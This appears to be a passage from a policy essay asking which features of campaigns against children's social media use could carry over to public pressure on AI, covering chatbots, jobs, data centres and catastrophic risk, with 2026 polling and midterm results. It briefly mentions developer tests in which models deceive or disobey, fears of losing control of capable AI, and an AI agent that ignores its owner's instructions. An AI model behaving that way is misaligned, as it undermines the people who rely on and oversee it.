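Some children also benefit. Common Sense Media, which wants under-18s kept off companion chatbots, found in 2025 that about four in ten teenagers who used them had applied social skills practised with a chatbot in real life. Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually opposes strict regulation of technology, warns that moral panic could cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Her warning applies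 more strongly to a ban on every chatbot than to SB 243, whose main duties are to respond to suicidal users and keep sexual material away from minors. Few children would lose anything useful under those rules.

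## Which features could carry over to public pressure on AI

Parents who campaign about chatbots could work with the same lawyers and senators as the social media campaigns, and use the same arguments, because the two problems are very similar. Other worries about AI are less like those about social media. Many people fear for their jobs, or object to having data centres near their homes, which are large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Some researchers and company leaders fear a catastrophe, for example if people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. The tactics that worked against Instagram will help with these worries only where the conditions that made them work are also present.

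### Worry and priority in the 2026 elections

Americans in both parties worry about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September poll of 2,140 adults, found that 64% thought so, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. In another September poll, half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). In October, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

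It is harder to say how much these worries affect votes. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI came last in a post-election poll, with 1% naming it as what drove their vote. But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both results can be right, because Cygnal's respondents apparently had to choose one issue from a list, while NBC asked about AI by itself. If the average voter rated five issues out of nine as major, a typical issue would score 56%, though only 11% of voters would put it first. Cygnal's 1% for AI is low even compared with that 11%.

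A campaign can succeed even when voters give its issue low priority. Australia's age limit brought Albanese no obvious electoral reward, and probably few voters there chose a party because of it. Buchanan's respondents also named AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries Democrats should crack down on. A politician who does what these voters want gains a little support at little risk, unless the industry fights back.

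The AI industry tried to fight back in the midterms. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, whose largest backer is the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

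These defeats don't show that voters were punishing the AI industry. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then had records in favour of AI, but that means little without the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats. The journalist Shakeel Hashim concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, but that the election result will have a large effect on AI.

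The local contests are better evidence because people voted directly on data centres. Opponents won 40 of the 41 local ballot measures, which were spread across ten states. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. Residents had often organised before these votes, so the results overstate the opposition in a typical town. But Newsweek also cites a Gallup survey from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

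### Eight features compared

The table grades eight features of the social media campaigns. "Likely" means the feature already works for an AI concern or needs little more to work, "partial" means a weaker version exists, and "unlikely" means campaigners would need something they cannot create. Jobs and data centres have separate columns because their grades differ so much.

| Feature | Children and chatbots | Jobs | Data centres | Catastrophe or loss of control |
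|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims with trusted relatives | Likely | Partial | Partial | Unlikely |
| Harm that parents see at home | Partial | Partial | Likely | Unlikely |
| A demand that fits in one number | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Partial |
| An action families can take without the state | Likely | Unlikely | Partial | Unlikely |
| Ready-made local networks | Likely | Partial | Likely | Unlikely |
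| Support across parties | Likely | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| An allied industry with its own quarrel | Partial | Partial | Unlikely | Partial |
| Internal company documents | Likely | Partial | Partial | Partial |

A campaign can have most of these features and still fail. New Zealand's had a specific number in its demand, famous supporters and the support of both main parties, but it could not overcome opposition from two small coalition partners.

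### Victims and visible harm

Ministers found it hard to refuse Ellen Roome, Emma Mason and the other bereaved parents in the social media campaigns. Campaigns like these need a named victim, a relative willing to speak in public for years, and a believable link between the product and the harm. Megan Garcia and the Raines meet all these conditions. Workers can speak for themselves, but it is usually hard to tell whether someone lost a job because of AI or because of a bad year, and an employer may blame AI for cuts made for other reasons. Many workers also still have the jobs they fear losing. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, could picture self-driving trucks running around the clock on his local motorway. People who live beside data centres have real complaints, but few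 are as grave as a child's death. Loss of control over AI has no victims yet, and the worst kind of catastrophe might leave no survivors to campaign.

Parents worried about phones without needing a study, because they watched their children use them at dinner and in bed. Concern about AI can spread in the same way only if ordinary people notice a harm and connect it with the product. People can notice higher electricity bills and connect them with data centres, although data centres are only one of several reasons why bills rise. The Democratic consultant Larry Huynh told Newsweek that voters were paying more for power while data-centre builders got tax breaks. Harmful conversations with chatbots are easier to miss because they take place in private. The Raines found their son's messages only after he had died. Families notice when someone loses a job, but they often can't tell whether AI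 was the cause.

### One number, and something to do

Much of the minimum-age campaign's strength came from asking for a specific age, 16. In *Why the World Is Drawing a Line on Social Media for Kids*, Haidt (2026) describes spending 12 days in Davos, London and Brussels asking leaders to adopt it. A number lets voters check whether a politician has kept a promise and makes a weaker compromise easy to spot. A numerical limit needs a body with the power to set it and some way to tell who is above or below it.

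For companion chatbots the number is 18, the minimum age in New York's bill and the GUARD Act. Some opponents of data centres have used a power limit. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio towns voted to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others approved outright bans. Campaigners on jobs have nothing comparable. In the discussion Mills reports, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said nobody yet had a robust set of answers. He mentioned rules on layoffs but doubted that officials could identify which layoffs AI had caused.

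For the risk of losing control of AI, lawmakers have used a threshold that few voters would recognise. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. This threshold will also become outdated as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. "Ban superintelligence" is easier to say. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and until the public wants it. More than 100,000 people signed, but experts do not agree on how to tell when a system has reached that level.

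Parent pacts gave people something to do before any law existed, which helped to recruit them, even though few schools reached the numbers the pacts needed. A pact works only if parents control what they agree to withhold and enough others join. Parents may not need others to join them in keeping a child off companion chatbots, because a child who doesn't use one isn't left out of the class chat. But that also weakens Haidt's best argument for a law, that parents are trapped by one another's choices. That argument applies better to AI for homework, if children who avoid it fall behind classmates who use it.

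Households can do little about AI's threat to jobs or the risk of catastrophe, since a family that gives up ChatGPT does not slow OpenAI down. But companies and countries face a collective action problem like the one parents face over smartphones. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of companies building the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump resists one because China might gain. A company that slowed down by itself would be in the position of a parent who holds out alone. A national law could remove this pressure among American companies, but no legislature can do the same for the United States and China.

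### Networks and parties

Much of the organisation that parents' groups needed already existed in schools, where parents share a chat group, see each other every day and know which head teacher to lobby. New York's campaign against AI in classrooms used the city's existing parent councils in the same way.

Data-centre opponents also started with local networks. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes the votes as part of a fight that Black environmental organisers have waged for years. By March 2025, Data Center Watch, a project that tracks the opposition, had counted 142 activist groups in 24 states. A data centre has a fixed site and needs council permission, so neighbours know where and when to object. A new campaign can also gain members quickly by attaching itself to a grievance that people already have. In *Data Centers Were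 on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, says rural Texans connected tax breaks for data centres with the closure of their schools.

Unions could do the same for jobs, and teachers' unions helped fund one of the groups that attacked pro-AI candidates in 2026. But only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Groups that want to pause advanced AI also have local chapters, but they must first find their members, because people who fear losing control of AI don't have a school, workplace or street in common.

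Support from both main parties protected the age limits in Australia and Britain from attack. Such support lasts only while neither side gains by opposing the measure. That still seems true of chatbots, since New York's legislators and a Senate committee both voted unanimously. On data centres, politicians are more divided by party than voters are. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the same discussion that the places restricting data centres differed little by party. But when Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic), Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. The parties' scores were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

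The midterms probably widened this gap. Democratic-aligned groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, by Newsweek's count. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that an exit poll published by the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. An advantage that large helps Democrats win elections, but it also gives Republicans a reason to treat opposition to data centres as a Democratic cause.

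The evidence of bipartisan support for addressing catastrophic risk is mixed. In an AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama, both signed the Future of Life Institute's statement. Public First backed candidates from each party so that both parties would treat the issue as their own. The Democrats it backed won, but most of the Republicans lost, so fewer Republicans in the next Congress will be indebted to it.

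### Allies and documents

News Corp's financial dispute with Meta gave Australian parents a newspaper campaign they could not have paid for themselves. A similar ally for a campaign on AI would need a large audience and a financial grievance against AI companies. Publishers, record labels and film studios are candidates because they have sued AI companies over copyright. But a payment can settle that kind of grievance. News Corp agreed to license its journalism to OpenAI in May 2024, the same month it launched its "Let Them Be Kids" campaign.

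Campaigners who fear an AI catastrophe have an unusual ally in Anthropic, which sells the technology they want to restrain. It gave Public First's non-profit arm $40 million, according to Gage. Public First, like Meta's app-store coalition, should be judged by whether it ever opposes its funder's interests. Strict testing rules would bind Anthropic, but they might burden smaller rivals more. A legislator could reasonably welcome Public First's support and still check which details it favours.

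Internal documents did more than any campaign to bring Meta to a settlement, but it took a whistleblower or a court to make them public. Lawsuits over chatbots could produce similar evidence, as the leak of Meta's chatbot policy already has. Documents have also leaked about jobs. In October 2025, the New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents that included plans to use robots to avoid hiring more than 600,000 people. Amazon said the documents gave an incomplete picture.

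A leak about catastrophic risk might embarrass an AI company less. Developers already publish tests in which their own models deceive or disobey, and their leaders warn of disaster in interviews, so a leak would expose less hypocrisy. A leaked document would matter most if it showed that managers had released a system against their safety staff's advice. California's 2025 law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, which makes them somewhat more likely to come forward.

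Mothers Against Drunk Driving helps show which features recur in a campaign on a different subject. Candace Lightner founded it in California in 1980, after a driver with earlier drunk-driving convictions killed her 13-year-old daughter, Cari. Relatives of other victims opened chapters across the country. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold some highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied. The group later pressed for a blood alcohol limit of 0.08%. Like the campaigns on children's phones, it had bereaved parents, a simple number, local chapters and support from both parties. It had no leaked documents, and it had to build its chapters from scratch, which suggests that a determined group can create its own network. Michigan and several other states had begun raising their drinking ages before Lightner started, so the campaign sped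 up a change already under way, as Australia's may have. Police can also use a breath test to check whether a driver has obeyed the law, an advantage that few campaigns about AI share.

### Which messages move people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) tests a complaint sometimes made by people who worry about AI's present harms, that talk of catastrophe distracts from them. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about catastrophic risk, and others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

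Legislators may respond to experts as readily as to stories. For a 2023 study, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff had emails about AI policy sent to more than 7,000 US state legislators. Emails with a story prompted about as much engagement as those with expert information. This is encouraging for people who warn about loss of control, since they can cite many experts but no victims. However, opening a link requires no commitment from a legislator, and neither experiment tested whether anyone would sign, donate or change a vote.

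Election advertising gives indirect evidence, because campaigns usually test a message before they pay to broadcast it. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Most linked the companies to the cost of living or to corruption. Protecting children was one of several less common themes. Tech Oversight wants candidates to attack the industry, so it has an interest in a large count, but no obvious reason to understate child safety. The most likely explanation is that both parties promise to protect children, so the subject is hard to use against an opponent. It may therefore suit a bipartisan bill better than an election campaign.

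### What campaigners say they learned

Haidt's main lesson is to act before a technology becomes entrenched. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that AI was "not yet entangled" in people's lives but would be in two or three years. In a post on After Babel, he and Zach Rausch argue that social media became so enmeshed in childhood that it is now very hard to remove, even though most parents think it harmful, and that AI companions are new enough to treat differently. The chatbot laws support his view to some extent, since lawmakers acted while the products were still new. But most American teenagers were already using chatbots by late 2025, so there may have been less time than he estimated.

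He also wants companies to show that a product is safe before children get it. In a broadcast clip transcribed in Grabien's *Social Psychologist Jonathan Haidt on A.I*, he asks schools to keep AI out of the early years and avoid "another uncontrolled experiment". The argument that companies should show safety first carries over further than most, because it doesn't depend on the users being children. The bill that Hashim expects Congress to pass in early 2027 would also put the burden of proof on companies, by making developers test their most powerful models and get approval for them.

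Haidt thinks campaigners should finish the social media fight as a step toward the one over AI. In *Expert Warns of Next Online Danger Coming for Kids*, Mattingly reports that Haidt expects the AI fight to be easier to win once the public accepts that social media is unsuitable for children. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said in the discussion Mills covered, "I understand the idea of starting with kids," but he thinks AI is moving too quickly and wants a federal agency that evaluates systems before release. The two disagree about how much time there is. Haidt's approach suits a slow harm to children better than a danger that might arrive within a few years.

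The technology writer Casey Newton sees a warning for AI in the same history. Congress argued about social media for years without regulating it, which left the job to judges and juries, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Newton adds that AI is developing faster and the stakes are higher. Lawsuits eventually changed Meta's products, but they took years and depended on injuries that had already happened. Persily similarly argued that liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for an existential one.

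*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Voters may want these rules without trusting Democrats to write them. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### Objections and replies

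Adults who supported an age limit for social media gave up nothing themselves, whereas many of the voters who would have to press for limits on AI use it at work or at home. This difference will matter a good deal if a campaign asks people to give up tools they like, but less if it targets systems that do not exist yet. When Buchanan told his focus groups that data centres power services such as Netflix and GPS navigation, participants replied that those already worked well and asked, "Why do we need more data centers?" People can value what they have and still see no reason to hurry towards the next version. Similarly, Lightner's supporters campaigned against drunk driving although they drove cars and many of them drank alcohol.

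Governments also have more at stake in AI than they had in Instagram. Australia and Britain could restrict American platforms with little harm to their own industries, while the United States, where the companies are based, has still passed no national age limit or duty of care. The decisions of the United States and China matter most for AI, and each country fears falling behind the other. Public opinion gives American leaders some room to restrict AI, since slightly fewer than half of adults told AP-NORC that competing with China was highly important, while about eight in ten said the same of human control. But voters rarely see the intelligence behind such decisions, and a president who believes a rival is close will probably discount a poll. Parents' campaigns offer no precedent for overcoming this obstacle.

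Campaigns about harms that have not happened have no bereaved parents to speak for them, which is a serious handicap, but an earlier campaign overcame this. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American mothers who feared nuclear war campaigned about the radioactive strontium that weapons tests were already putting into milk and children's teeth. Women Strike for Peace brought tens of thousands of women onto the streets in November 1961. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave outside campaigners, including these women, much of the credit for moving Kennedy towards the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. People worried about losing control of AI might likewise campaign about smaller, present harms with the same cause, such as an AI agent that ignores its owner's instructions.

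The treaty is also a warning, because it dealt only with the part of the problem that reached children. Testing moved underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Framing AI as a child-safety issue could have a similar result. If Congress accepted the White House's offer to trade KOSA for a block on state AI laws, parents would get the law they wanted, but everyone else would lose protection. Complaints about data centres have a similar weakness. A Senate bill to stop households paying for grid upgrades, which failed before the election, would have addressed the most common objection to data centres without changing what companies do inside them.

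Supporters of starting with children can reply that broader laws can follow. Australia passed its wider duty of care two years after its age limit, and Marsha Blackburn's concern for child safety helped to save every state's AI laws in 2025, including those unrelated to children. A children's law seems to make later laws easier to pass if it leaves other regulatory powers alone, and harder if campaigners agree to give up those powers in exchange for it.

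Moving quickly risks weak enforcement, as in Australia, where most under-16s stayed on the platforms. A regulator of advanced AI would have to watch only a handful of developers instead of millions of teenagers, but its inspectors would need to judge whether a system is safe, and the companies know far more about that than any official. Local bans on data centres are easier to enforce because a council can see whether anyone has built one, but, as Newton points out, the company can build it elsewhere. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the capacity that companies plan to add in the United States. Residents could therefore delay advanced AI without intending to, though a delay caused by anger over electricity bills would probably end when the bills fell.
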